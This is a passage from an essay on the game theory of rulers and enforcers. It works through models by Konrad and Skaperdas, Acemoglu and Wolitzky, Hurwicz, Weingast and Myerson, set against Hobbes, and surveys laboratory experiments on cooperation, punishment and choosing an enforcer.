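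Suppose villagers produce 50 and hide enough of it in the forest that the ruler can take only 20 per cent, leaving them 40. The ruler then builds a road, which increases trade and raises output to 60 but also lets his tax collectors reach the forest, so he can now take 40 per cent. The villagers keep 36, which is less than they had before the road.

According to Anderlini and colleagues, one reason enforcement never arises in Moselle and Polak's model is that robbers are no easier to rob than anyone else. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether robbers holding loot are in fact easier to rob, and partly on what people would have had without a ruler.

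*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) models how a ruler could arise by force. People choose to be farmers or bandits. Each farmer has one unit of effort and spends x of it on guarding the crop and 1 − x on growing it. In the main example, guarding protects a share x of the crop from bandits, so the farmer's payoff is x(1 − x), which is highest when x is one half. Farmers then produce half of what they could and lose half of that, keeping 0.25 each. People switch occupations until bandits also get 0.25, at which point half the population are bandits.

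A ruler can hire guards, who protect crops more efficiently than farmers can alone. He also needs an elite corps to watch the guards and collect tribute. Whether the farmers gain depends on how well they can hide crops from the ruler. If he is no better than the bandits at taking crops, farmers still keep 0.25 each and he gets the whole benefit of his protection.

If he is better at it, a farmer who spends x on guarding might keep only a share x² of the crop. The farmer then spends two-thirds of the available effort on guarding, produces a third of a unit and keeps 4/27 of a unit, or about 0.15. The table shows what happens in a population of 1,000 when a single ruler needs an elite corps of 100:

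| | Farmers | Total output | Each farmer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ruler | 500 | 250 | 0.25 |
| Ruler no better than bandits at taking crops | 720 | 360 | 0.25 |
| Ruler better than bandits at taking crops | 810 | 270 | 0.15 |

The stronger ruler eliminates banditry, and his subjects lose about 40 per cent of their income. If he needed an elite corps of 200, total output would fall to 240, below its level under anarchy.

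Olson's ruler and Konrad and Skaperdas's ruler both want revenue. Olson's can credibly hold his tax at a moderate level, but Konrad and Skaperdas's takes whatever farmers fail to protect, so farmers waste effort on protection. A ruler who could commit to lower taxes might gain from doing so. This makes limits on a ruler valuable to him as well as to his subjects, at least if somebody can enforce them.

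### Competing protectors

Customers in most markets benefit when sellers compete, and Nozick's clients benefit from competing protection agencies as long as they can switch between them. But Konrad and Skaperdas argue that for much of history farmers were tied to the land and couldn't move to the estate of a lord who promised lower tribute, so lords competed for them by fighting.

Each lord in their model hires warriors as well as guards, and the lords divide the farmers between them by a contest formula like Hirshleifer's, with m no higher than 1. The more decisive fighting is, the more warriors each lord hires, which leaves fewer people to farm. Since all the lords do the same, none gains territory.

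Anyone can become a lord, so new ones keep appearing until a lord earns barely more than a farmer. By then, total output is back to roughly what it was under anarchy, and lords, guards and warriors consume what bandits used to take. If the lords are better than bandits at taking crops, output could end up even lower.

Farmers could do better by protecting themselves collectively. In the same example without lords, farmers who contribute voluntarily keep about 0.27 each in groups of ten and 0.35 in groups of two. They keep less in larger groups because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit from their own contribution. Self-governing groups therefore tend to be as small as collective defence allows.

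The small size of self-governing groups becomes a problem when there are lords nearby. With two lords in the example, the citizens of a self-governing group have to spend half their time defending themselves, and end up with less than half of what a lord's farmers keep. This happens even though Konrad and Skaperdas assume that the citizens share external defence equally, with no free riding. Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which such a group could survive beside predatory lords, though they don't claim to have ruled it out in general. In these examples, a village that was better off governing itself than under any lord would still give up its independence, because its neighbours already had lords.

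## When is a group better off with an enforcer, and what keeps the enforcer honest?

The rulers in the previous section imposed themselves on their subjects. Suppose instead that a group could appoint one of its own members to punish cheats. The group could then threaten cheats with punishment, but it would have one fewer worker. It would also have to give the enforcer some reason to do the job, since punishing a cheat takes effort and mostly benefits other people.

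### Losing a worker to gain a threat

In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) compare a group in which everyone works with one in which a single member enforces. The group has k + 1 people who interact repeatedly and see everything that happens. In each round, each worker, or producer, chooses how much to cooperate, for instance how much effort to put into repairing the village's dykes. Cooperating at level x lowers the producer's payoff by x and raises every other member's by f(x), and each extra bit of effort adds less benefit than the last.

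If everyone is a producer, the strongest threat available is the grim trigger. A producer who stops cooperating saves x in every round from now on, and loses the others' contributions, worth k·f(x), in every round from the next one. The highest level of cooperation the group can sustain therefore satisfies

x = δk·f(x).

Now suppose that one of the k + 1 people is an enforcer, who doesn't repair dykes but can spend y on punishing a cheat, who then loses g(y). The rules are simple:

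- If a producer cheats, the enforcer punishes the cheat once, and everyone cooperates as usual in the next round.
- If the enforcer lets a cheat go, the producers stop cooperating for good.

The highest levels of cooperation and punishment under these rules satisfy

x = g(y) and y = [δ/(1 − δ)]·k·f(x).

In the first equation, a cheat loses as much from the punishment as they would have given up by cooperating. In the second, the enforcer loses as much by punishing as they would if all future cooperation ended. The enforcer has a stake in that cooperation because the dykes protect the enforcer's house too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that the enforcer could instead live on a tax on the producers' output.

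The second equation has a 1/(1 − δ) that the grim trigger's doesn't, because the enforcer compares the cost of a single punishment with the benefits of every later round, while a producer under the grim trigger compares a cost in every round with a benefit in every round. The enforcer will therefore bear a much larger cost to punish than a producer will bear to produce.

The following example is not from the paper. Let f(x) = √x, g(y) = y and δ = 0.2. In a group of four producers, √x = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so each cooperates at 0.36. With three producers and an enforcer, √x = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and each producer cooperates at 0.5625. The table shows what everyone gets per round in groups of three sizes:

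| Group | Cooperation by each producer | Each producer gets | Enforcer gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, no enforcer | 0.36 | 1.44 | – | 5.76 |
| 4, with enforcer | 0.5625 | 0.94 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| 7, no enforcer | 1.44 | 5.76 | – | 40.32 |
| 7, with enforcer | 2.25 | 5.25 | 9 | 40.5 |
| 11, no enforcer | 4 | 16 | – | 176 |
| 11, with enforcer | 6.25 | 16.25 | 25 | 187.5 |

In the group of four, the enforcer makes the others work harder but lowers the total, because enforcing takes up a quarter of the workers. In the group of 11, the total rises from 176 to 187.5. Seven is the smallest group in which an enforcer raises the total, and 11 is the smallest in which the producers themselves gain.

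An enforcer is most useful to people who are too impatient to manage alone but patient enough to keep the enforcer working. In the group of four, producers with δ of 0.5 or more can reach the ideal level of cooperation without an enforcer, so appointing one would only waste a worker. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that a group should appoint an enforcer if its members are patient, if it is large or if punishment is effective. But they prove only that an enforcer then raises the maximum cooperation the group can sustain, and more cooperation can come with lower welfare, as in the group of four.

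They also show that an enforcer definitely makes the group worse off if the first unit of effort spent on punishment does no more than (1 − δ)/(1 + δk) units of harm, a threshold of 0.5 in the group of four and about 0.27 in the group of 11.

### Who gets the job

Acemoglu and Wolitzky assign the roles of producer and enforcer, and don't model how the group fills them. A group could find this hard. In the table's group of 11, everyone would accept an enforcer, but everyone would also want the job, because the enforcer gets 25 and the others get 16.25. This is Hampton's problem of choosing a sovereign, and a ballot or a lottery might solve it.

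In groups of seven to ten, an enforcer raises the group's total payoff but leaves each producer slightly worse off. Seven people could agree to draw lots for the job, which would give each of them 5.79 on average, compared with 5.76 without an enforcer. But the six losers would then get 5.25 each and would prefer having no enforcer. The winner's gain of 3.24 would be just enough to cover their combined loss of 3.06, but nobody could force the winner to compensate them once in office.

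### Why shunning the cheat can backfire

If the other producers also stop cooperating for a while after someone cheats, the enforcer is less willing to punish the cheat. In the group of four, with cooperation at 0.5625, a one-round stoppage by the other two producers would reduce the cheat's payoff by 0.2 × 2 × 0.75 = 0.3, but it would reduce the enforcer's payoff by the same amount. The enforcer was willing to give up 0.5625 to punish the cheat because full cooperation would follow. With the stoppage, it is willing to give up only 0.2625.

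Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm the enforcer does per unit of effort. If each unit does two units of harm, the stoppage adds 0.3 to the cheat's losses and removes 0.6. If each unit does only half a unit of harm, it adds 0.3 and removes 0.15. The table shows the highest cooperation that three producers and an enforcer can sustain:

| Harm per unit of enforcer's effort | Punishment only | Punishment and a one-round stoppage |
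|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.21 |

Four producers without an enforcer manage 0.36, so a sufficiently clumsy enforcer reduces cooperation even with the others' help.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that if an extra unit of effort the enforcer puts into punishment always does at least one unit of harm (g′(y) ≥ 1), no equilibrium sustains more cooperation than one that relies on a single punishment by the enforcer. This holds whatever the benefits of cooperation are. If several enforcers watch the same producers, each can be less effective. With three, each needs to do only a third of a unit of harm per extra unit of effort.

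When punishment is less effective than this, the best arrangement adds what they call repentance. For one round after the punishment, the cheat works at the usual level while the others do little or nothing. How much the others should cut back depends on the point at which another unit of the enforcer's effort would do exactly one unit of harm:

- If the enforcer wouldn't go past that point even with full cooperation to look forward to, the others shouldn't cut back at all.
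- If the enforcer would reach it even when the others stop completely, they should stop completely.
- In between, they should cut back just enough to leave the enforcer willing to go that far.

If the group can exclude the cheat alone from the benefits of cooperation, ostracism replaces repentance.

The enforcer also shouldn't punish the same offence twice. Cheats who will be punished tomorrow regardless of what they do have less reason to work then, and spreading each punishment over several rounds helps those who plan to cheat in all of them.

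Effective policing works this way. People don't stop paying their taxes because a neighbour commits a burglary, but they might if the police never arrested burglars. However, like the grim trigger, the threat against the enforcer may not survive renegotiation, since everyone would be better off overlooking a single lapse.

### Enforcers among people who see little

In a large group, people may see only their own dealings and perhaps a few others, so a breakdown in cooperation spreads from person to person. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that it spreads more slowly when there are enforcers, because people stop cooperating only after they see someone cheat and an enforcer fail to punish it, whereas without enforcers seeing someone cheat is enough. An enforcer who fails to punish can therefore enjoy other people's cooperation for longer, which weakens the threat of losing it.

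Even so, enforcers sustain more cooperation than contagion alone if punishment is effective enough or people are patient enough. Contagion is the best such a group can do without enforcers, so in those cases enforcers beat every arrangement without them.

The disadvantage disappears if people can see what happened in their current partners' last encounter. In the next round, an enforcer who let a cheat go meets people who know about it. If the level of cooperation is high enough to begin with, the group can sustain as much as it could if everyone saw everything. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that no other arrangement does better when enforcers know the whole history, as a police force that shares its files might, and producers don't treat partners differently because of who they are.

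Without that condition, they find an exception that depends on the enforcers' ignorance. Four producers and two enforcers split at random into two groups each round. If a producer cheats three times in a row in front of the same colleague, but not always the same enforcer, the colleague stops cooperating for good. The enforcer at the third offence still punishes the cheat, because an enforcer who has seen at most one of the earlier offences expects cooperation to resume. The cheat suffers both penalties, and cooperation rises from 493.827 to 493.830. That gain is too small to be much of a reason to keep enforcers uninformed.

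Enforcers have a larger advantage when people make mistakes. Suppose each of 11 people slips once in a thousand rounds. Under the grim trigger, any slip ends cooperation, and the first comes after about 90 rounds on average. With ten producers and an enforcer, cooperation ends only if a producer slips and the enforcer then slips too, which happens about once in 100,000 rounds. This gives even small groups a reason to want an enforcer, which the comparison of totals in the first table leaves out.

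### Do courts replace gossip or rely on it?

In the first table, larger groups do better with or without an enforcer, because everyone sees everything and benefits from everyone's work. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, finds a different pattern among traders who mostly meet people close to them geographically, economically or socially. More distant partners offer larger gains, but news of cheating rarely reaches them. Everyone can be honest without an enforcer only if the trading world is small. If it grows past that size, honest trade is likely to shrink, because people meet their neighbours less often.

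An outside enforcer is costly and becomes useful only when the world is large enough. Even then, people may be no better off than in a small community that governs itself. People do worst in worlds of intermediate size, which are too large for gossip to work and too small for an enforcer to be worth much.

Social distance may be partly a matter of choice. *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* argues that people in large and varied populations can use signals to reduce their social distance from strangers before they trade, and uses precolonial Africa as an example. If so, a large market doesn't always need an enforcer, although a signal is useful only if it is harder for cheats to give than for honest people.

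Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, point out that Dixit's enforcer detects and reports cheats but can't force them to do anything. They replace it with a court that can penalise cheats but knows less about the trade than the traders do and sometimes fails to recognise a valid claim.

Suppose a court upholds half of all valid claims and suing costs the victim 1. Damages must be at least 2, or the victim won't sue. If cheating gains 5 and defending the case costs the cheat 1, damages must be at least 8 to deter cheating. Since courts usually award roughly what the victim lost, they are of little use in small disputes. Gossip works better there, because people mostly make small deals with neighbours, who hear when someone cheats and have less to gain from cheating themselves.

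Courts and reputation can reinforce each other. When a deal is so valuable that the court's expected penalty isn't quite enough to deter cheating, the added risk of a bad reputation may be. But Masten and Prüfer find that courts also make gossip less effective, because someone who has heard that you are a cheat may still deal with you if the deal is large enough for a court to protect it.

A court that protects only some deals can undermine the small deals it doesn't cover. Suppose cheating a neighbour gains 0.4 today, the next deal is worth 1, the discount factor δ is 0.6, and the next partner has an 80 per cent chance of having heard about the cheating and refusing to deal. Cheating then loses the cheater 0.48 in expected future trade, so people stay honest. Now a court opens that can protect 30 per cent of deals. Partners in those deals no longer refuse, so the expected loss falls to about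 0.34, which is less than the 0.4 gain, and neighbours start cheating each other in deals too small to take to court.

Jackson and Xing (2019) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts*. In their model, people trade with strangers on a market that the government polices, and exchange favours within a community that polices itself. Convictions for cheating on the market are public, and the community may ostracise anyone convicted. Suppose that a cheat gains 5 and the government catches half of all cheats. A fine alone would have to be at least 10 to deter cheating, but if convicted cheats also lose favours worth 6, a fine of 4 is enough.

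The models differ on what people do when they learn that someone is a cheat. In Masten and Prüfer's model, traders keep dealing with the cheat if the law protects them. In Jackson and Xing's, neighbours exchange favours that no court enforces, so they have good reason to care about a conviction. Both could be right about different parts of the same person's life. For example, a shopkeeper may sell to a convicted fraudster who pays in cash but refuse to leave the children with him.

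In Jackson and Xing's model, communities need to be fairly active to have any effect. Someone who exchanges very few favours with neighbours has little to lose by letting them down, so in equilibrium communities either support a substantial amount of exchange or disappear. People do best to use only the market when enforcing contracts is cheap, a mixture of market and community when it is moderately expensive, and only the community when it is very expensive.

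A corrupt court can lose the help of neighbours who would otherwise shun the people it convicts. Suppose that 10 people in 100 cheat, and a decent court convicts eight of them and one innocent person. Eight of the nine people convicted are then guilty. If a corrupt court convicts the same eight and 24 innocent people, only a quarter are guilty, and neighbours have much less reason to shun them. If they stop shunning them, the court's fines have to deter cheating alone, and the court is also worse at telling cheats from honest people. Jackson and Xing also find that countries with both strong communities and the rule of law tend to be richer than the two would predict separately, but they don't treat this correlation as proof of cause.

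Masten and Prüfer apply their model to medieval Europe, where state courts replaced merchants' own courts. They suggest that better ships may have been enough to cause this change, because better ships raised the value of distant trade, for which coercive courts work best. The usual explanation is that states grew stronger. Masten and Prüfer's suggestion is plausible, though they found surprisingly little documentary evidence that the threat of ostracism had ever enforced the merchant courts' decisions.

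### Who guards the guardian?

So far we have considered only enforcers who fail to punish, but an enforcer could also steal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the same threat of losing everyone's cooperation can deter theft, if people can see it as easily as they can see a failure to punish. The threat cannot deter a large enough theft, however. In the group of 11, the enforcer values all future cooperation at 6.25, and each producer receives benefits of 22.5 in every round. An enforcer who could seize a third of one producer's benefits in a round, or 7.5, would do so even if everyone then stopped cooperating for good.

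In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a sovereign bound by law would need a judge with the power to punish him. That judge would be a new sovereign who needed a judge in turn, and so on without end. Hobbes concludes that the highest authority must answer to nobody.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) took up Juvenal's question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He began by objecting to the idea that an equilibrium needs no enforcement. A set of rules may be an equilibrium among legal moves, but people can also make illegal ones, such as taking bribes. A model of enforcement therefore has to include those moves and what happens to people who make them.

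Hurwicz then gives several ways the chain of guards can end. Some enforcement needs no guards. For example, spikes can slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some people, whom Hurwicz calls "intervenors", have the integrity to resist corruption and the power to stop it in others. Ambition can also motivate people to stop corruption. In one of his examples, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials who wanted promotion set up a sting and had them arrested.

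The chain can also form a circle. In Hurwicz's example with three guards, the first protects the treasure and checks on the third, who checks on the second, who checks on the first. Elections create a larger circle, in which police watch citizens, supervisors watch police, and citizens vote corrupt supervisors out of office.

A circle of guards who watch one another answers Hobbes's claim that the chain of guards must either go on forever or stop at someone unaccountable. But Hurwicz assumes that watching works. A circle makes honesty possible without guaranteeing it, because three guards could also split the treasure. They all stay honest if each expects the others to report theft, but if each expects the others to take a share, nobody reports anything.

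Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcers also depend on the cooperation of the producers they punish. In an extension closer to a modern state, each level of enforcers punishes the one below, and only the highest faces the threat of a general collapse of cooperation. A lower-level enforcer who shirks therefore does little harm if the level above notices.

### When citizens have to act together

Citizens can discipline a ruler only if enough of them act at once. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem that is especially hard because citizens' interests differ. Limits on government last only if officials see respecting them as in their own interest.

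Suppose a ruler tries to seize 6 from one of two groups, A and B, chosen at random each round. Resisting costs each group 1 and succeeds only if both resist. When the ruler robs A, B gains nothing immediately by helping. But if B's refusal would end their alliance for good, B can expect to lose 3 per round from then on. B therefore helps if δ is at least 0.25.

The ruler can make this harder by sharing the loot. If B gets 2 of the 6 for staying quiet, B gives up 3 rather than 1 by helping A. B's expected future losses also fall to 2 per round, because B will sometimes receive a share instead of being robbed. B now helps only if δ is at least 0.6. If the ruler promises always to rob A and share with B, and B believes it, B won't help, however patient B is.

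The two groups also need to agree on what counts as robbery. If A thinks a new tax is illegal and B thinks it is a fair charge for the army, B may not join A in resisting it, even if B doesn't mean to betray anyone. A written limit makes it easier for them to act together. Weingast applies the model to pacts between elites and to England's Glorious Revolution in the seventeenth century.

Hobbes objected that no judge could settle a dispute over a ruler's conditions. His objection is partly right when the conditions are vague. But if a breach is obvious to everyone, people don't need a judge to identify it, and a ruler who expects them to resist together has good reason not to commit one.

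### Why a ruler might want supporters who can depose him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that even a selfish autocrat needs limits. To win power, a leader has to promise rewards to the captains who will fight for it. After winning, the leader would rather not pay them.

In Myerson's model, a ruler collects revenue from an island until a challenger appears and they fight. Each side's chance of winning depends on its number of captains, through the same kind of contest formula as in the previous section. In the main example, revenue is 90 a year, a challenger appears about once every five years, each fight costs a captain 5, and people discount the future at 5 per cent a year. If both sides have 30 captains, a captain will fight only if he expects to receive at least 2.5 a year. At that income his position is worth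 10, so an even chance of keeping it just covers the cost of 5.

Paying all 30 captains takes 75 of the 90, and leaves the ruler with a position worth 100. Whether the ruler pays depends on what happens to a ruler who doesn't:

- An *absolute* ruler loses only the captains he cheats, because the others don't find out.
- A ruler with a *weak court*, where captains meet and talk, loses all of them, but stays in power until the next challenger arrives. Keeping the whole revenue until then is worth 360, so he cheats.
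- A ruler with a *strong court* falls as soon as the captains lose confidence in him. Cheating is then worth nothing, so he pays.

The captains can work this out before the first battle. An absolute leader can't recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 12 captains, and a leader with a weak court can't if his rivals have more than about 16. Against rivals with 30 captains, only a leader whose supporters could remove him has any chance of winning. The chance to compete is worth 50 to such a leader, so it is in his interest to accept the risk of removal.

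A council of equals doesn't solve the problem as well. If captains share the revenue equally, each new captain reduces everyone's share, so they admit fewer. Against a rival with 30 captains, they would choose only 22 and win about 39 per cent of the time. This gives some support to Hobbes's preference for monarchy over rule by an assembly, but not to his case for absolute monarchy.

Between battles, Myerson's ruler hardly needs his captains, since people obey him because they expect others to. Myerson illustrates this with two peasants who arrive at the same ripe field. If both claim the harvest, they fight, but if the ruler awards it to one, the other does best to give way. The ruler gets his revenue by selling these decisions. The captains' main hold over him is that he will need them in the next fight.

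### Hobbes's unlimited sovereign

In Myerson's model, a leader can raise an army only if his captains share an understanding of which acts would justify deserting him. If they all believed, as Hobbes did, that nothing could justify it, they couldn't trust the leader's promises, and he would have no army. Hobbes could accept that a ruler depends on his supporters' strength, but Myerson's result challenges his central claim that they have no right to withdraw it.

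Hobbes's best reply is that a court able to depose a ruler will sometimes do it by mistake. Myerson assumes that captains complain only when the ruler has cheated one of them. Suppose instead that a court wrongly deposes an honest ruler about once every 20 years, and that everyone in the regime then loses their position. Adding this to Myerson's equations reduces each side's equilibrium force from 30 captains to about 25, and the value of ruling from 100 to about 82. Rulers and captains could tolerate those losses, but the calculation leaves out the harm their battles do to everyone else, and Hobbes cared most about the misery of civil war.

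Tyrants who terrorise their own supporters are another difficulty. Myerson mentions Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who kept their courtiers too suspicious of each other to act together, and treats such cases as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged their leader. That may explain how those rulers gained power, but it does little to help people already living under one. A ruler who faces no serious challenger can do without his captains' willing support for a long time.

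A court may also not be enough. In Myerson's model, its power rests on shared expectations, because each captain deserts if he expects the others to. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that the threat of rebellion is credible only when a dictator's allies have a real opportunity to rebel, however well a legislature or party helps them share power. Meng similarly argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader only when they strengthen his potential challengers by giving other members of the elite access to the state. A council that controls neither troops nor money may therefore be of little use to its members, even if it meets every week.

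A strong court protects the captains but not the peasants. Myerson notes that a ruler can cheat people the courtiers regard as outsiders and lose no support at court. The protection reaches further if the courtiers come to see other breaches, such as the ruler ignoring a constitution he has sworn to uphold, as a sign that he will cheat them next. Myerson adds that military competition has often forced states to extend political rights because they needed more people to fight. Hobbes's subjects would be most likely to get such protection under a sovereign who needed their help to defend himself against dangerous neighbours.

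## What happens in experiments that start without a ruler?

In theory, patient people can keep the peace without a sovereign, but they can also fight forever, and the theory rarely predicts which they will do. Experiments can show what people tend to do in such games, and whether those without an enforcer will create one if given the chance. Researchers usually pay participants according to how well they do in the game, so the payoffs matter to them, though not very much.

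A laboratory game can't last forever, so after each round a computer randomly determines whether there will be another. If the chance of another round is always 90 per cent, people who care only about their average earnings face the same choice as in an endless game with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. They never know which round will be the last, so they can't rule out cooperation by reasoning backward from it.

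### Two people who keep meeting

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Two people stayed together for each repeated game, or match, and saw everything the other did. They had no enforcer and could punish only by defecting. They then played further matches, which let them learn from experience. The table shows how often Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that people cooperate in the first round of a match, for one fairly mild set of payoffs:

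| Chance of another round | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Players hardly respond to the chance of another round at first, but after several matches they respond strongly, as the theory predicts. People in Hobbes's state of nature might not survive the mistakes they would make while learning.

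Even experienced players often defect when cooperation is an equilibrium. In the seventh match, 49 per cent of people began by cooperating where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent where it couldn't. The 49 per cent is an average, and rates varied widely between experiments. With δ = 0.875, 86 per cent cooperated in one experiment, but only about a third did in another where a betrayed player lost about ten times as much.

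Anyone unsure of their partner has to consider how much they would lose if betrayed, so Dal Bó and Fréchette also apply a stricter test. They ask whether cooperating is the better choice for someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to play the grim trigger or to always defect. Where it isn't, people cooperate about as rarely as they do when they meet only once, even if cooperation is an equilibrium.

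With the payoffs from the first section, cooperation passes this test once δ reaches 0.6. If the victim of a betrayal gets −99 instead of 0, δ must reach about 0.98. With that payoff and a δ of 0.9, two people could in theory keep cooperating, but these results suggest that most pairs wouldn't. This is an extrapolation, since no experiment in the survey made betrayal nearly so harmful to the victim.

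Noise reduced cooperation less than the theory might suggest. In one experiment in the survey, with δ = 0.9, players received a report of their partner's choice that was wrong a tenth of the time. After some practice, 61 per cent cooperated in the first round when each player saw only their own report, compared with 65 per cent when everyone saw the true choices. Many players waited for two or three bad reports in a row before they punished anyone, a rougher rule than the finely tuned strategies in the theory.

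The reports have to be reasonably accurate. In another experiment, 78 per cent of people cooperated at first when reports were correct 90 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent when they were correct 60 per cent of the time. From their pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect about 43 per cent if the players met only once. The less accurate reports therefore seem to have removed the whole benefit of meeting again, even with a δ of 0.967.

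### Strangers who change partners

John Duffy and Jack Ochs tested whether the threat of contagion deters cheating. Their subjects played in anonymous groups of six or 14 and changed partners at random every round, with δ = 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation soon fell to the level they would expect from a single meeting, although contagion could have sustained it in groups of both sizes.

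Camera and Casari's *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future* found more cooperation in anonymous groups of four with δ = 0.95. But in a group that small, each player has a one-in-three chance of meeting the same person again in the next round. The payoffs were also mild enough that many people would have cooperated in a single meeting. A later analysis of strategies in these games found that about a third of players cooperated whatever others did, which doesn't deter anyone from defecting. In a group of 14, cooperation was closer to the level for a single meeting.

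Camera and Casari also varied what people could see. When everyone saw all the choices in the group but no names, cooperation was no better by the last match than when people saw only their own encounters. It rose significantly only when they could see who had done what. The survey gives the following figures for how often people in the named condition cooperated in the second round:

| | Partner cooperated in round 1 | Partner defected in round 1 |
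|---|---|---|
| **Same partner as in round 1** | 96% | 40% |
| **New partner** | 89% | 62% |

People did punish offences against others, as community enforcement requires. But their cooperation fell by 27 percentage points when a partner had defected against someone else, compared with about 56 points when the partner had defected against them. A cheat who keeps changing partners is therefore punished fairly lightly, even in a group of four where everyone knows who cheated.

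Money may let strangers cooperate without knowing who has helped others before. The Living Library summarises an experiment by Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni in which people could help anonymous strangers. Cooperation fell as groups grew, even with the same payoffs and available information. When the researchers introduced worthless tokens, people began to give tokens in exchange for help and to demand them for their own help. A token works like a simple record of past help that its holder can carry to the next stranger. Tokens don't prevent theft, however, and the experiment's rules gave people no way to steal them.

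### Would people set up an enforcer?

Letting individuals pay to punish each other raises cooperation in repeated games but not average earnings, according to Dal Bó and Fréchette. People who cooperate and never punish do best. They free ride on the punishers, so a group has reason to look for another arrangement.

In an experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006), people chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members couldn't. Most chose the group without sanctions at first, but nearly everyone was in the group with them by the end. This shows that people can come to prefer living with punishment, but not that they could create it, because the researchers had set up both groups in advance.

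In the experiment by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl described earlier, people formed enforcement bodies themselves. But once a body existed, its members had to contribute, so none of them could test its authority by refusing.

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compared a punishment fund with punishment by individuals. In the main condition, 40 people in groups of five played 25 rounds. Each could take a safe €0.40 or join a common project, where a contribution of €0.50 grew to €1.55 and the participants shared the total. Participants could pay €0.50 in advance towards a "police" fund, which took €1 from each free rider for every person who had paid. They could also pay €0.50 after seeing who had contributed, to take €1 from a particular type of offender.

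For the first ten rounds, the police punished only those who hadn't contributed, and people made little use of either the police or individual punishment. The researchers then extended punishment to people who contributed but didn't help to punish. In the last ten rounds, most members of a group paid for the police 87.5 per cent of the time on average, and individual punishment almost disappeared.

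This matches the prediction of the evolutionary model by Sigmund and colleagues, but the fines made the police unusually easy to start. If all five people take part, someone who neither contributes nor pays for the police saves €0.69 but loses €1 in fines if even one other person pays for the police. Unlike in the earlier night watch example, one payer is therefore enough to make everyone else want to pay.

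The police were also expensive. Full cooperation gives each person €1.05 a round without any punishment, but €0.55 when everyone pays for the police, not much more than the safe €0.40. In the condition where the police were the only form of punishment, average earnings fell by about a third after the change. Traulsen and colleagues say that Hobbes's aim was to prevent the worst outcome rather than achieve the best, and that fairly describes these groups' results.

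### Giving one person the power to punish

An experiment closer to Hobbes's covenant let people give their punishment power to one another. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) put 350 students into fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. Each student received 20 units of money a round and could contribute to a project that multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided the result equally among the group. Contributing all 20 returned 6 to the contributor, so a student earned 14 more by contributing nothing.

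Everyone could see what the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 and cost the target an amount equal to the punisher's power, which started at 1. In 27 of the groups, members could give some or all of their power to others from the third round on, and could change their minds every round.

Concentrating power makes punishment much cheaper. A student with a power of 1 could spend at most 10 points to take 10 from a free rider, which was less than the gain from free riding. A student with all five units of power could take 15 by spending 3, and would get back 6 if the free rider contributed fully in the next round. In practice, power was less concentrated than this, and the strongest member's power rose by only about 0.02 a round on average.

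Cooperation declined in groups that couldn't transfer power, but rose slightly on average in groups that could. Second-order free riders, who left punishment to others, tended to give their power to people who contributed and punished free riders, which made the punishment more effective. The most powerful members used their power mostly against free riders and earned less than average, so they weren't simply maximising their own earnings.

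Being able to choose the distribution of power seems to have mattered. Gross and colleagues gave another 27 groups the same distribution, round by round, without letting them choose it. Cooperation in these groups declined at a rate not significantly different from that in groups with fixed, equal power. However, the cooperation estimates for chosen and imposed power overlap. The difference in earnings is clearer, as they grew significantly faster where people could choose.

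Cooperation rose in only 17 of the 27 groups that could choose. The other ten started with similar levels of cooperation and gave away similar amounts of power for most of the game, but they didn't reliably give it to the member most willing to punish free riders. Here people needed to agree on somebody who would punish free riders, which qualifies Hampton's claim that they mainly need to agree on somebody.

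Groups may find this easier when one member is obviously strongest. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015), group members differed in their ability to punish. The groups tended to leave punishment to the strongest member without discussing it, even when that member lost money by punishing. But the researchers had decided who was strong.

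### Groups that need an enforcer most

The people who can't cooperate without an enforcer may also be the least able to create one. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, tested this by putting people who had cooperated in an earlier game in some groups and people who hadn't in others. Both kinds of group generally obeyed and contributed a lot when the experimenters imposed rules with high punishments, but when groups had to develop their rules by voting, the uncooperative ones failed to reach high cooperation.

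This is probably the best laboratory evidence for the dilemma behind Hobbes's circle. The uncooperative people did well under an enforcer but didn't vote for a strong enough one. Real populations are mixed, however, so a cooperative minority might set up an enforcer that the others then obey, as Zenzinger suggested. That can't happen in groups made up entirely of uncooperative people.

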